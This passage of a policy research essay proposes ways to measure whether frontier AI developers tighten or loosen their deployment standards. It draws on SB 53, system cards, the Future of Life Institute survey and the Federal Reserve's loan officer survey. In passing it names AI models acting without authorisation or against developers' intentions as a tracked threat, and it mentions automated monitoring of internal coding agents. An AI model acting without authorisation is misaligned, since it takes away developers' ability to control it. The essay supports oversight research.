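Suppose Heron's developer has a voluntary policy requiring a month of red-team attacks and a compliance framework requiring "appropriate" red-team attacks. SB 53 makes the developer follow the framework, but the developer could shorten the voluntary requirement to a week without changing the framework. Breaking the voluntary policy wouldn't in itself break the framework, although SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

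When Anthropic moved its security-audit provisions into the compliance framework, their wording became looser, but the legal consequences of ignoring them probably became more serious. Recording only one of these changes would be incomplete.

The best solution is a single list of each company's commitments, with one column for the wording in each document and another for its legal force. When two documents both apply, the stricter wording is the current standard. With this list, an observer can see when a commitment has moved between documents and avoid counting it twice. The list also has to cover documents held outside a company's ordinary website, such as Anthropic's compliance framework.

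Companies can avoid publishing separate documents for their legally required and voluntary commitments. METR (2025) drafted an example of a single framework that draws on both the EU Code and SB 53 and marks which legal provision each passage comes from. A company could mark its voluntary commitments in the same way, so that readers would need only one text and one changelog.

In its December post, Anthropic also argued that SB 53 prevents developers from "quietly" abandoning their transparency commitments as models improve or competition grows. The law does make it harder to stop publishing altogether, but a developer can still loosen the standards it publishes if it gives a justification. Two months after the post, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause from its voluntary policy.

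### System cards and risk reports

System cards began as a voluntary practice, and Ziosi and colleagues note that developers have adopted them unevenly. SB 53 now lets developers include their release reports in system cards, so one card can contain both legally required and voluntary information. Researchers should track the two kinds as separate series. If a developer keeps summarising its risk assessments, as the law requires, but stops publishing how often its filters fail, a combined count of disclosures might barely change even though the most useful number is missing.

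System cards also change after publication. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded an edit to the card for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic had added a changelog noting a 10 July update to the results on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and instructions for reproducing them. The edit made the card more informative, but a researcher who copied the score in early July might have a different figure from one who copied it in August, though neither made a mistake.

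Scores can be compared over time only if the developer runs the same test in the same way. When the developer replaces a test that has become too easy, the observer should look for a model that was scored on both tests, so that the old scores can be linked to the new ones. Without such a model, the new scores have to be treated as a separate series.

Anthropic introduced risk reports with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. They are closer to what an observer wants to measure than a model or system card, because they give the company's overall judgement of the risk from its models, while a card mostly covers a single release. They could provide a regular series of reported residual risk, but the company making each judgement also wants to use the models.

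Anthropic's alignment ratings show how hard such a series is to interpret. The company released both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, rating overall alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions) as "very low" for the first and "low" for the second. Judging by the ratings alone, Anthropic accepted more risk the second time.

That may be true, but Anthropic could also have assessed the same amount of risk differently. It might have found a new way for a model to cause harm, lost confidence in an old test, or redefined the labels. In any of these cases, Anthropic might also have rated Opus 5 "low" under the later method, so the higher rating could reflect a more careful assessment.

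The fairest check would be to rate Opus 5 again using the method for Opus 5.5. If Opus 5 came out as "low", that would show that the assessment had changed. If it stayed "very low", that would show that Anthropic considers Opus 5.5 riskier and accepted the increase. Its standard might still not have loosened, because the old rule might always have allowed a model rated "low". An observer would also need evidence that Anthropic would previously have held such a model back.

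The labels also reveal little about the size of a change in risk. Suppose "very low" meant less than one chance in 10,000 a year, and "low" meant anything from there to one in 1,000. A rise from 9 to 11 in 100,000 would change the label to "low", and it would stay there even if the risk then grew eightfold, to 90 in 100,000.

The two labels alone therefore support recording only that the reported residual risk rose and that the direction of the standard is "cannot tell". Anthropic could make the labels more informative by defining each one as a range of probabilities and re-rating the previous model whenever it changes its method. Re-rating one old model takes little work compared with testing a new one.

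### The Hiroshima framework and the Transparency Index

The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework is voluntary. Companies that take part answer the same questions about how they apply the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development publishes the answers. An observer can then compare a company's answers with its previous ones or with a rival's. However, the answers are the companies' own descriptions. Companies can also stop taking part, so an observer measuring change over time should compare only those that answered both times and report how many did.

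The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an academic scorecard in which outside researchers grade what developers disclose. According to Zhu's summary, its results improved at first over successive editions, then declined. This should caution anyone relying on public documents, because a developer that discloses less will leave more gaps in every other data series.

But the index measures openness, which can move in the opposite direction from deployment standards. If Heron's developer cut its testing from a month to a week and published both figures, its standard would have loosened despite its excellent transparency. The average score can also fall because the researchers add secretive companies or harder questions. To isolate a real change in openness, an observer should recalculate the average using only the companies and questions that appear in both editions.

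### When a new duty breaks a series

A disclosure law changes what outsiders see on the day it takes effect, even if developers behave as before. Suppose Heron's developer releases ten models a year. Outside groups test eight of them, and the developer departs from its framework twice. Before the law, it discloses only five of the outside tests and neither departure. After the law, it discloses all eight tests and both departures.

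| | Before the law | After the law | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases known to have outside tests | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 in both years |
| Known departures | 0 | 2 | 2 in both years |

The outside tests alone would suggest that the developer had become stricter, and the departures alone would suggest that it had become laxer. Treating the undisclosed cases as unknown avoids the first mistake. The share of releases with outside tests was between 50% and 100% before the law and 80% afterwards, so it could have risen or fallen.

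The best way to compare disclosures from before and after a new law is for the observer, or preferably a regulator, to ask the developer to fill in the new form for the year before the law as well. EU signatories should often be able to do this, since they must keep technical documentation on each model for at least ten years after it goes on the market. If the earlier year can't be covered this way, the observer should mark a break in the data where the law took effect and measure change only within the periods before and after it.

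Several breaks in the disclosure record fall close together. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), EU duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Developers may report more fully once a regulator can demand documents, so analysts need to mark both dates. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin in 2028. The set of covered companies can also change. A developer may cross California's revenue threshold, and from 2027 a state department will recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

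Zhu looked for an effect of SB 53 by comparing framework revisions from before and after January 2026. On the strict reading, 60% of material changes were silent before that date (92 of 153) and 67% after it (160 of 239). With three revisions on one side of the date and five on the other, the comparison can't show that the law made anything worse, but there is no sign of improvement.

Another weakness of the comparison is that 86 of the later changes come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which isn't the document Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53. The result holds without that revision, since 102 of 153 changes (67%) are still silent. A proper test would compare revisions of the legally required frameworks themselves, but too few of those are public yet.

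### What regulators could publish

The AI Office and California already receive, or can request, much of the information missing from public measures. They could publish some of it as totals that don't name companies.

| Held by | Unpublished information | Possible yearly figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Safety margins in model reports | Developers that raised, lowered or kept their required margin |
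| AI Office | How outside evaluators influenced decisions | Share of releases that developers changed or delayed after outside advice |
| AI Office | Forecasts of reaching the next risk tier | Median gap between the forecast and actual dates |
| AI Office, on request | Failures to follow the framework | Number admitted, by type of commitment |
| California | Assessments of risk from internal use | Developers reporting higher, lower or unchanged risk |

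The first and last of these compare each developer's report with its own previous one, which is the safest way to use confidential reports because two developers may mean different things by a "low" risk from internal use. The regulator would also have to say how many developers changed their assessment method, or the totals would have the same problem as Anthropic's two ratings.

The main obstacle is the small number of frontier developers. If the AI Office announced that one of six developers had lowered its safety margin, and five had publicly said that they hadn't, everyone would know which one had. If only two developers had models in the top cyber tier, each could work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total. A regulator could refuse to publish any figure based on fewer than five developers, and could combine several risks or a whole year of reports to reach that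 number. Combined figures would be less detailed, however. One might show that three developers had loosened a standard, but not whether it concerned biology or cyberattacks.

The EU and California place different legal limits on publication. The EU treats information sent under the Code as confidential under the AI Act, though publishing figures that identify no company would probably be compatible with that. The California Legislature required yearly anonymised reports from 2027 on critical safety incidents and reports from employees. It did not require such reports on internal use, and it told the Office of Emergency Services to restrict the summaries about internal use to staff with a specific need to know. The Office might therefore want explicit permission before publishing even the number of developers that reported higher risk than a year earlier.

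## Designing a repeated survey of developers and their staff

Regulators publish few of the reports that developers send them, and each law has its own schedule and definitions. A survey body could instead ask every developer the same questions at the same time, and repeat them for years. The US Federal Reserve runs a similar survey of banks, asking senior loan officers every three months whether their banks have tightened or eased lending standards. Its charts for business loans go back to 1990. Like AI developers, banks largely decide for themselves how much risk to take, and outsiders can see the loans they make more easily than the reasons for them.

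### How the loan officer survey works

The Federal Reserve's *Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices* (2026) asks, as its main question, how a bank's standards for approving business loans have changed over the past three months. Loan officers choose one of five answers. In January 2026 they answered as follows for loans to large and medium-sized firms.

| Answer | All banks | Large banks | Other banks |
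|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened considerably | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tightened somewhat | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Remained basically unchanged | 50 | 18 | 32 |
| Eased somewhat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Eased considerably | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Net percentage | +5.3 | −5.3 | +10.5 |

The last row is the survey's headline measure.

**net percentage = percentage that tightened − percentage that eased**

The Federal Reserve's *October 2025 Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices* (2025) describes this number in fixed terms. A net percentage of up to 5 counts as "basically unchanged", up to 10 as "modest", up to 20 as "moderate", below 50 as "significant", and 50 or more as "major". The January figure of 5.3 was therefore a modest tightening. If one of the fifty unchanged banks had eased, the figure would have been 3.5, or basically unchanged.

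The net percentage measures how widespread a change is but gives little information about its size, because it counts "considerably" the same as "somewhat". It also gives every bank equal weight. In January no large bank tightened and one eased, so the modest tightening came entirely from smaller banks.

An AI survey should copy an instruction that the Federal Reserve prints above its question about banks' lending policies. A bank whose policies haven't changed in three months must answer "unchanged", even if those policies are strict or lax by longer-term norms. Without this instruction, a bank that tightened sharply once might keep reporting "tightened" for years because its policies still felt tight. Similarly, if Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in one period and kept the same rule in the next, its second answer should be "unchanged".

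Second, a bank that changes how it enforces an existing policy must report that as a change in policy. An AI developer would likewise report a change if its staff started to read "meaningful uplift" more generously.

The survey also separates standards, which determine whether a bank approves a loan, from terms, which are the conditions on the loans it approves. The two can move in opposite directions. In the same round that showed a modest tightening of standards, ten banks narrowed the margin they charge large and medium-sized firms over the banks' cost of funds and two widened it, a net easing of 14%. An AI developer could likewise demand more evidence before approving a release while letting more people use the models it approves.

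Banks that report a change then rate possible reasons for it as not, somewhat or very important. Eight of the ten banks that gave reasons for tightening in January 2026 said a reduced tolerance for risk was important. Only one of the fifteen that answered the matching question about easing cited an increased tolerance for risk. All sixteen that rated competition as a reason for easing called it important.

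Loan officers sometimes admit to taking more risk, though they may find it easier to blame competitors. In the Federal Reserve's *April 2018 Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices* (2018), between a fifth and a half of the banks that had eased business lending cited increased tolerance for risk. The survey lists this reason separately from the outlook for the economy, and a survey of AI developers could make a similar distinction. A developer could say whether it now thinks its models are less dangerous or has become more willing to accept the danger, which observers can't tell from its conduct alone.

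### Asking how strict a standard is now

Answers about change don't show how strict a developer's standards are, even when combined across survey rounds. Suppose Heron's developer reports "tightened considerably" once and then "eased somewhat" three times. Its standards could now be stricter than at the start, laxer or about the same, because nobody knows how large each change was. A long run of "unchanged" doesn't show how strict the standards are either, since a very lax developer and a very strict one could both give that answer.

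A level question asks how strict the standard is now. The Federal Reserve has included one in its survey of banks every July since 2011, according to LSTA (2024), a trade association for the American loan market. Banks compare their current standards with the midpoint of their range since 2005. In July 2024 they reported that standards were tighter than the midpoint for every category of loan.

Answers to the two kinds of question don't always agree. In that same round, banks said they had kept tightening in most categories during the second quarter, as they had in the first. Yet they rated the level of their standards as less strict than a year earlier in every category except home loans. Some of this could be real, for instance if different banks answered or if some had eased the previous autumn. But loan officers may also get used to strict standards and stop thinking of them as strict.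 Answers to a level question that relies on memory can therefore drift, so the survey body should tie the question to something fixed.

The midpoint would be a poor reference point for AI developers. The first safety frameworks date from 2023, so a developer has only a short range to compare against, and one unusual year could move the midpoint a lot. A fixed date is better, provided the developer keeps a written record of the standards it applied on that date.

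### The Future of Life Institute's company survey

The Future of Life Institute already surveys AI companies for its twice-yearly AI Safety Index. Its summer 2026 form has 35 questions, mostly multiple choice. Sixteen cover whistleblowing, seven cover outside testing before release, three cover internal deployment, and nine cover safety practices, frameworks and teams. The Institute emailed the form to companies on 20 April 2026, allowed them to skip any question, and later published the answers under each company's name.

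The Future of Life Institute mostly asks companies about their current practices. A company can state that its whistleblowing policy hasn't changed since last year, but no general question covers whether its deployment standards have tightened or eased. An observer has to infer that by comparing editions. The questions seem stable enough to try this, since the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) lists 33 under the same four headings.

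OpenAI's answers on internal deployment are the easiest to follow, and they are clearly "unchanged". In summer 2025, winter 2025 and summer 2026, it told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after many teams inside the company had access to the model.

OpenAI did change its answer about what it requires before using a model internally. In the Future of Life Institute's *Internal Deployments* (2025), as in the summer edition before it, OpenAI said that models at or approaching "Critical" capability would need extra safeguards during development, and that it had no models at that level. In 2026 it wrote that internal deployment becomes a concern at "High" cyber capability, one level lower. It also described an automated monitor that reviews the work of all its standard internal coding agents.

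The monitoring is probably a tightening. But OpenAI wrote its answer under "Other" instead of choosing one of the Institute's options, and it didn't say what a High model must pass before staff can use it, so a coder should record a new safeguard in the conduct record and "cannot tell" for the rule. OpenAI also seems to have carried over some of its old text. Its 2026 answer about safeguards refers readers to question 24, which was the right number until the Institute added a question earlier in the form.

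The answers on outside testing are harder to compare. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), Z.ai said it had commissioned outside tests of its most capable model from CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, but in 2026 it said it had commissioned none. Z.ai may have stopped using outside testers, or it may have decided that CAICT doesn't meet the Institute's definition of independence.

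Companies were supposed to answer for their most capable public model, but the 2026 form still listed the models from the previous edition, including Z.ai's GLM-4.6. OpenAI and Google DeepMind ignored the list and answered for newer models. If Z.ai followed it, its two answers contradict each other about the same model, and its practice may not have changed.

A count of testers would mislead too. METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release but not GPT-5.5, and OpenAI explained that METR had limited capacity and was busy with a longer assessment of the company. Losing a tester for that reason doesn't mean the standard has loosened. A new question in 2026 also showed that earlier answers naming outside testers didn't establish that those testers were independent. The Institute defines an independent tester as one with no financial or governance ties to the company. Asked about each tester, OpenAI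 listed only METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties, although it had also named Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio as outside testers. Google DeepMind said it pays its testers, but that payment never depends on their conclusions.

The Institute also asks for the longest period that any outside tester had continuous access before release. In winter 2025 four companies answered, with periods ranging from "more than two weeks" to "more than five weeks". In 2026 only two answered, and both chose "more than two weeks". Testing time may have shrunk, or the companies that gave testers longer may have skipped the question. A cut from twenty days to fifteen would not show up in the survey, because both fall in the "more than two weeks" band.

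The number of companies that return the form overstates how many answer a given question, as the counts for internal deployment show. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) welcomed five companies' participation in the winter edition as a win for transparency.

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that returned the survey | 3 | 5 | 5 |
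| Answered whether outside tests came before broad internal use | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Answered what testing they require for internal use | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Answered which safeguards they require for internal use | 3 | 4 | 2 |

In each of the 2025 editions, one company said it had no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployment. In the summer edition, that company was xAI. No company gave that answer in 2026, but xAI didn't return the form that year, so the change may not reflect progress.

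A survey body should send each company its entries to check before publication, because the tables can contain errors. The 2026 tables appear to print Google DeepMind's comment about Gemini 3.1 Pro in both Google DeepMind's column and OpenAI's, under the question of whether the company released the same version it had tested.

### A questionnaire for AI developers

An AI counterpart to the loan officer survey could keep the Institute's best factual questions and add questions about change. Each developer would give one official response. The person responsible for release decisions would sign it after consulting the staff who run the tests. If several people at each company could respond separately, the largest companies would count for more.

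A six-month survey period is better than a three-month one because some developers make no major deployment decision in a given quarter, and a run of empty answers would be of little use. Respondents would have trouble remembering much longer periods. The Federal Reserve gave banks eleven days to answer its October 2025 survey and published the results a month after the deadline, which seems a reasonable timetable to copy.

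The survey should cover four threats. Three are the ones that frameworks most often address (biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research), and the fourth is models acting without authorisation, which was OpenAI's main worry about GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers should answer separately for internal use and external release. This makes eight combinations, about as many as a busy official will fill in carefully.

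The form would begin with these instructions: "Imagine that the same model, with the same test results, had come up for approval at the start and at the end of the period. Answer 'unchanged' if you would have made the same decision, with the same conditions, both times, however strict or lax your standards are. Count a change in how you apply a rule as a change in the rule." A developer that gave Heron stronger filters than Egret under an existing rule would therefore answer "unchanged".

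The questions could then read as follows.

1. Over the past six months, how have your standards for approving a model changed? (Tightened considerably, tightened somewhat, unchanged, eased somewhat, eased considerably, or no standard in this area. Answer for each threat, for internal use and external release.)
2. For models you would approve in any case, how have the conditions of use changed, such as who may use them, what the filters block and what you monitor? (Same answers.)
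3. If you reported a change, which parts of the standard changed, and in which direction? (Threshold, safeguard required, evidence demanded, exceptions, consequence of failing.)
4. How important was each of these reasons? (New evidence about the danger; new evidence about safeguards; a competitor's release; more or less willingness to accept risk; legal requirements; cost or delay. Not, somewhat or very important.)
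5. Once a year: compared with the standards you applied on 1 January 2026, how strict are your standards now? (Much stricter, somewhat stricter, the same, somewhat laxer, much laxer.)
6. A new model doubles the scores of volunteers planning to make a known pathogen, compared with volunteers using search tools. Its filters blocked 98 of 100 attacks in a month of red-teaming. No competitor offers a comparable model. Would your current standards allow broad internal use, access for vetted companies, general release, or release of the weights?
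7. How many models finished training, entered broad internal use, went on general release, or were delayed or withheld over safety or security? How many times did an executive overrule the reviewers or waive a required test?
8. For each model released or put into broad internal use, which outsiders tested it first, for how many calendar days, and was the version they tested the version you deployed?

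Question 3 is divided into the five components of a deployment standard, so a developer that raises its blocking rate but widens its exceptions can report both changes. Coders can also compare the answers with changes they find in the framework's text.

Question 6 gives the level question a fixed reference point. The Federal Reserve did something roughly similar in its October 2025 loan officer survey, which asked banks how likely they were to approve particular kinds of application compared with the start of the year. Banks were more likely to approve loans to firms with little exposure to trade and less likely for firms with a lot. A single answer about lending standards would have hidden that split. In the AI survey, a developer that would have given Heron only to vetted companies in January but would release it to everyone in July has loosened its standard, even if it answers "unchanged"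 to question 1.

A hypothetical answer doesn't commit the developer to anything, and the scenario will become dated as models like the one described become common. The survey body could use two scenarios, one that most developers would approve and one that most would reject, so that it can detect both tightening and loosening. When it replaces a scenario, it should ask about both the old and new ones for one round.

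Questions 7 and 8 ask for facts, some of which outsiders can check. Answers about releases and named testers can be compared with the public record and the testers' own reports. Checking answers about withheld models and waived tests would require access to company files, which outside auditors may soon have. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If its contract allowed, an auditor could confirm a count without publishing the files behind it. The paper also describes three bills in Congress that would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. A regulator could run the survey itself and might be able to require answers, though developers would then answer with the regulator's other powers in mind.

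### Nine respondents instead of eighty

The loan officer survey of October 2025 had replies from 65 domestic banks and 16 US branches of foreign banks. In a survey of that size, one bank moving from "unchanged" to "eased" lowers the net percentage by about 1 point. In a survey of nine AI developers, the number in the Institute's Index, the same move lowers it by 11 points, and a move from "tightened" in one round to "eased" in the next lowers it by 22.

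The Federal Reserve's verbal bands don't work for a survey of nine developers. The net percentage can only be a multiple of 11.1, so it can never fall in the "modest" band. If one developer eased and the others didn't change, the result would count as a "moderate" easing. Two developers easing would count as "significant" and five as "major".

In a survey of nine developers, one mistaken or careless answer shifts the result as much as a real change by one developer. The usual sampling error isn't the problem, because nine developers could be nearly the whole frontier industry, and a real change by one of them may matter a great deal. Suppose no developer has changed its standards, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a tightening and a 5% chance of wrongly reporting an easing. The survey would then show a net change of at least 11 points in about half of all rounds. With 80 banks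 making mistakes at the same rate, the net percentage would fall outside the "basically unchanged" band in only about one round in nine.

Adding up answers across threats helps less than the larger number of answers suggests. Nine developers with eight answers each would give 72 answers, almost as many as the banks provide, but a developer that eases its standards for every threat would change eight of them and again move the total by 11 points. Adding more companies helps only if their standards matter. A survey of twenty developers would cut the effect of one answer to 5 points, but several of the extra companies would have no model near a dangerous threshold and would answer "unchanged" for years.

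The survey body should publish how many developers moved in each direction, such as "two tightened, six unchanged, one eased". Readers can then see how few developers caused a change, and the survey body doesn't have to describe one company's decision as a moderate easing across the industry. Developers that didn't answer should have their own count. A chart with one row per developer and one column per round would be more useful, because it would show whether the same company keeps easing its standards or different companies ease in different rounds. However, developers would have to give up their anonymity.

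Equal counting gives a company with a few thousand users the same weight as one with hundreds of millions. Suppose the survey body instead weights answers by each developer's share of use, and Heron's developer has 30%. If only that developer eases, the weighted figure falls by 30 points instead of 11, which better reflects how many people the decision affects. But anyone who knows the weights can work out which company it was. Share of use is also the wrong weight for internal deployment, where a small company with the most capable model might pose the greatest risk. The survey body could avoid weights by publishing separate counts for developers with a model above a dangerous-capability threshold and for the rest, as the Federal Reserve does for large and other banks. With nine developers, though, one group might contain only two or three.

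Anonymity is hard to keep in groups that small, as it is with the regulators' totals. The Federal Reserve withholds a figure from its charts when three or fewer banks answer. It left such figures out in 2018 and set them to zero in 2025. An AI survey should leave them out, because a zero looks like a report of no change.

Even the three-respondent rule would almost always keep an AI survey from publishing why developers had eased. In January 2026, 16 of the 57 banks that answered the main question gave reasons for easing. The same proportion of nine developers would be two or three.

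The Institute avoids the problem by naming everyone, but it has to ask companies not to share anything confidential. A mixed arrangement would probably lead developers to disclose more. The survey body could publish the factual answers to questions 7 and 8 by name immediately, since much of that information is already public or should be. For questions 1, 2, 5 and 6, it could at first publish only counts. It could combine the reasons given over two years and release every named answer after three years. Developers would know that someone will eventually compare their answers with their actions, while their competitors would learn little of immediate use. Customers and regulators would have to wait for the named answers, so the arrangement suits a study of trends better than a warning system.

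### Asking the staff

Employees can report things an official answer might leave out, such as a test the company cut short or a reviewer it ignored. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs an anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey has a five-minute core and a ten-minute extension. Every question is optional, and respondents don't have to say where they work.

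AIWI asks staff whether they know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist for disclosing them. The answers could show whether a company would hear about a loosened standard from its own staff, but the listed topics don't include whether standards have tightened or eased. AIWI promises a report but says it doesn't compare or rank companies, so the survey isn't designed to show that one company has changed relative to another.

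An anonymous survey also has to keep out impostors. AIWI recruits through channels that give some indication of who respondents are, includes trivial questions that only insiders could answer, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the form, and removes contradictory responses. These checks are sensible but make anonymity harder to protect. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. AIWI may mean only that it keeps no identifying metadata, but employees deciding whether to risk their jobs would want to know exactly what it records.

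To measure change, a staff survey would also need respondents to name their employer, or choose it from a list, and say roughly what kind of work they do. They should have worked there for the whole period being compared, since someone who joined in May can't compare June with January. The survey body could withhold a company's results unless at least ten people there had answered, and combine job types when reporting them separately might identify someone.

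The questions should be about what employees see for themselves. Few engineers know how executives weigh residual risk, but many would know whether their own team had less time to test the latest model than the one before it. Researchers might ask, "Did your team finish the tests it had planned before the model went into broad internal use?" and "Did anyone change a threshold or a test after seeing a result?" Each question needs a "don't know" option, because guesses would make the results look more precise than they are.

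Fifty responses from one company make the estimate for that company more precise, but the survey still covers only nine developers. An average across all employees would mostly reflect the companies whose staff were most willing to respond, so it makes more sense to compare each company's staff answers with its official one. If Heron's developer reports that its testing standards are unchanged, but twelve of the fifteen testers who respond say they had less time than before, the survey body can ask the developer or its auditor about the reported cut in testing time.

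## Biases in what developers say about themselves

Between 1967 and 1983, American banks told the Federal Reserve in nearly every survey that they had, on balance, tightened their standards for business loans. *Survey Evidence of Tighter Credit Conditions* (Schreft and Owens, 1991) puts the average net tightening at 17%. Each answer describes a change over three months, so taken literally, the answers imply that standards were "unbelievably stringent" by late 1983. Yet business lending grew by about 10% a year, without adjusting for inflation, from 1973 to early 1984, according to *Listening to Loan Officers* (Lown, Morgan and Rohatgi, 2000). The banks were probably biased towards reporting tightening, and AI developers could easily show the same bias in a survey.

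### Why banks kept reporting tightening

Schreft and Owens suspect that bankers feared closer scrutiny from their regulator if they admitted easing, especially if their answers weren't anonymous. Lown and colleagues add that bankers may have innocently compared their standards with some long-term idea of normal instead of with the previous quarter.

The best sign of bias comes from comparing answers to two related questions. From 1967 to 1977, the Federal Reserve asked banks whether their lending standards had changed and how willing they were to make longer-term business loans. The answers were closely correlated (0.88), but on average a net 18% of banks reported firmer standards, while a net 2% reported being less willing to lend. A constant bias in the question about standards would produce this pattern. The gap isn't proof of bias, because a bank can become pickier about borrowers while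 staying just as keen to lend, but the test is easy to run. An AI survey could ask developers whether their standards have changed and also ask a more neutral question, such as whether their last model spent more or fewer days in testing than the one before it.

Fear of the regulator can't fully explain banks' answers, because banks did report a net easing from August 1980 to November 1981. It peaked at 20% in May 1981, just when the Federal Reserve replaced its written questionnaire with telephone calls from its own officers, which should have made banks more reluctant to admit easing. Schreft and Owens attribute the reported easing to the wording of the question, which then asked about standards for loans at the prime rate. This was traditionally the rate for a bank's best customers, but it had risen above the average rate on business loans. Because prime-rate loans had such a good margin,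 banks could be less choosy about who got them.

Banks may also have eased standards in steps too small to report. Lown and colleagues found that lenders tighten abruptly but ease gradually. A loan officer whose bank eased a little every quarter could honestly answer "unchanged" each time, and then report the next sharp tightening in full.

### Biased answers that still predicted lending

Lown and colleagues tested whether bankers lent less after saying they were tightening. They compared each quarter's loan growth with the net percentage of bankers who reported tightening the quarter before, controlling for earlier loan growth, interest rates, and either economic growth or loan demand. In 1973–84, an extra ten points of net tightening was associated with annualized loan growth about 2.4 percentage points lower. In the 1990s, the difference was 0.8 to 2.3 points, depending on the exact years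 and controls.

So the answers contained real information, even in the years when they look most biased. They could still have been biased, though. If every bank exaggerated by the same amount each quarter, all the net percentages would be too high, but their ups and downs would predict lending just as well. Lown and colleagues also added up the reported changes over time, which should give the level of standards. This total worked less well than the other measures they tried, as one would expect if each quarter added a little false tightening.

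Schreft and Owens advise comparing each result with earlier ones. In May 1991 at most 17% of banks reported tightening on balance, which matched the average since 1967, so Schreft and Owens didn't consider it unusual.

This advice works only while the bias stays the same. Lown and colleagues calculate an average of 1.7% for mid-1990 to 1998. A reading of 17% is almost one standard deviation above that average, which is a clear tightening. Bankers may have become franker by the 1990s, or the decade may have been easier for borrowers. We can't tell which from the averages alone. An AI survey would at first have no earlier rounds to compare with.

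### Removing the effect of outside conditions

A bank may tighten its lending standards because a recession is coming, not because it has become more cautious in general. In *Changes in Bank Lending Standards and the Macroeconomy*, Bassett, Chosak and colleagues (2012) tried to separate these two causes using 3,204 answers from 68 banks between 1991 and 2012. They predicted each bank's answer from its previous answer, demand for its loans, the economic outlook, sentiment in financial markets and its own finances. They treated the part they couldn't predict as the bank's independent change in standards.

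The adjusted series had a correlation of only 0.60 with the original. For example, banks reported a massive tightening at the end of 2008, but the model would have predicted most of it from the collapsing economy and investors' fear of risk.

Bassett and colleagues also subtract each bank's own average answer, so that a bank's habit of leaning towards "tightened" is removed and only departures from it remain. Suppose Heron's developer answers "tightened" in nine rounds out of ten. Its one "unchanged" answer would then stand out as unusually lax, and the survey body should ask about it. But the developer may really have tightened nine times, and the method would then erase that trend.

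The rest of the adjustment would work badly for AI developers. Bassett and colleagues wanted to isolate the supply of loans, so they removed changes in tolerance for risk, which someone studying AI developers usually wants to keep. The sample would also be far too small, since nine developers answering twice a year would need 178 years to give 3,204 answers. The same-model instruction in the questionnaire is a simpler substitute, because the respondent, rather than the statistician, holds conditions constant.

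The larger obstacle is that AI has no equivalent of loan volume. Banks report their lending in their accounts every quarter, whether or not they answer a survey. The number of models a developer releases is a poor substitute. A developer might tighten its standards and still release as many models as before because its filters had improved, or ease them and release fewer because training ran late. Days of outside testing and the share of dangerous models under restriction are better measures, but few such figures exist, and they often come from the developer itself. Lown and colleagues used 34 quarters of data for their main test of the 1990s. An AI survey held twice a year would take 17 years to collect as many observations.

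Another check on what banks report, asking their borrowers, does carry over to AI developers. Small American businesses regularly answer a survey about how easily they can borrow, and they had no reason to flatter the banks. Lown and colleagues found that fewer of these businesses reported easier credit when more banks reported tightening. Outside testers and vetted customers could similarly report how long they had with a model and what conditions the developer attached.

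### Looking good without lying

The Future of Life Institute gives companies' answers to the panel that grades the companies, and it says it can't independently verify individual companies' claims. Companies therefore have a reason to present themselves favourably, which will usually mean sounding stricter than they are.

Developers can mislead a survey without saying anything false. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), observe that Anthropic's February revision lowered none of its existing safeguards but weakened its commitment to add stronger ones in future. A company in that position could truthfully tell a survey that it had reduced no safeguards. Signs of this problem include a general answer to a specific question, or a form on which the company has answered only the easy questions. The survey body can reduce the problem by asking for numbers, and by asking about present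 safeguards and future requirements separately.

AI developers may fear their regulator more than banks did. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer that admitted applying an unchanged rule more loosely might be supplying evidence against itself, and answering "unchanged" would be safer. If developers report stricter standards in the round after a new penalty takes effect, while testing times and restrictions stay the same, fear is a likely cause. The remedy is to withhold individual answers from anyone who can impose the fine.

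However, not every strategic answer makes a developer look strict. Bassett and colleagues note that banks might answer to influence monetary policy. Similarly, an AI developer that wants binding rules for the whole industry has a reason to blame its competitors whenever it loosens its standards.

### Reluctance to call a change an easing

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, complains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many people treated the old policy as a "sacred cow" and saw any less binding revision as inherently dishonourable. He worries that this makes people afraid to admit mistakes. That seems right, and it would also make them reluctant to report their standards as "eased" on a form.

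Karnofsky describes the revision as mainly learning from design flaws. He may well be correct, but a respondent who thinks this way could sincerely report an improvement where a coder would record a loosening. This bias, too, pushes answers towards "tightened" or "unchanged". If it is present, almost no survey respondents would report easing their standards, while a comparison of the frameworks' texts would find many weakened commitments, as Zhu's did. Asking which requirements no longer apply should work better than asking whether standards have eased, because respondents can answer without accepting an unflattering label.

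### Pressure on the risk assessment itself

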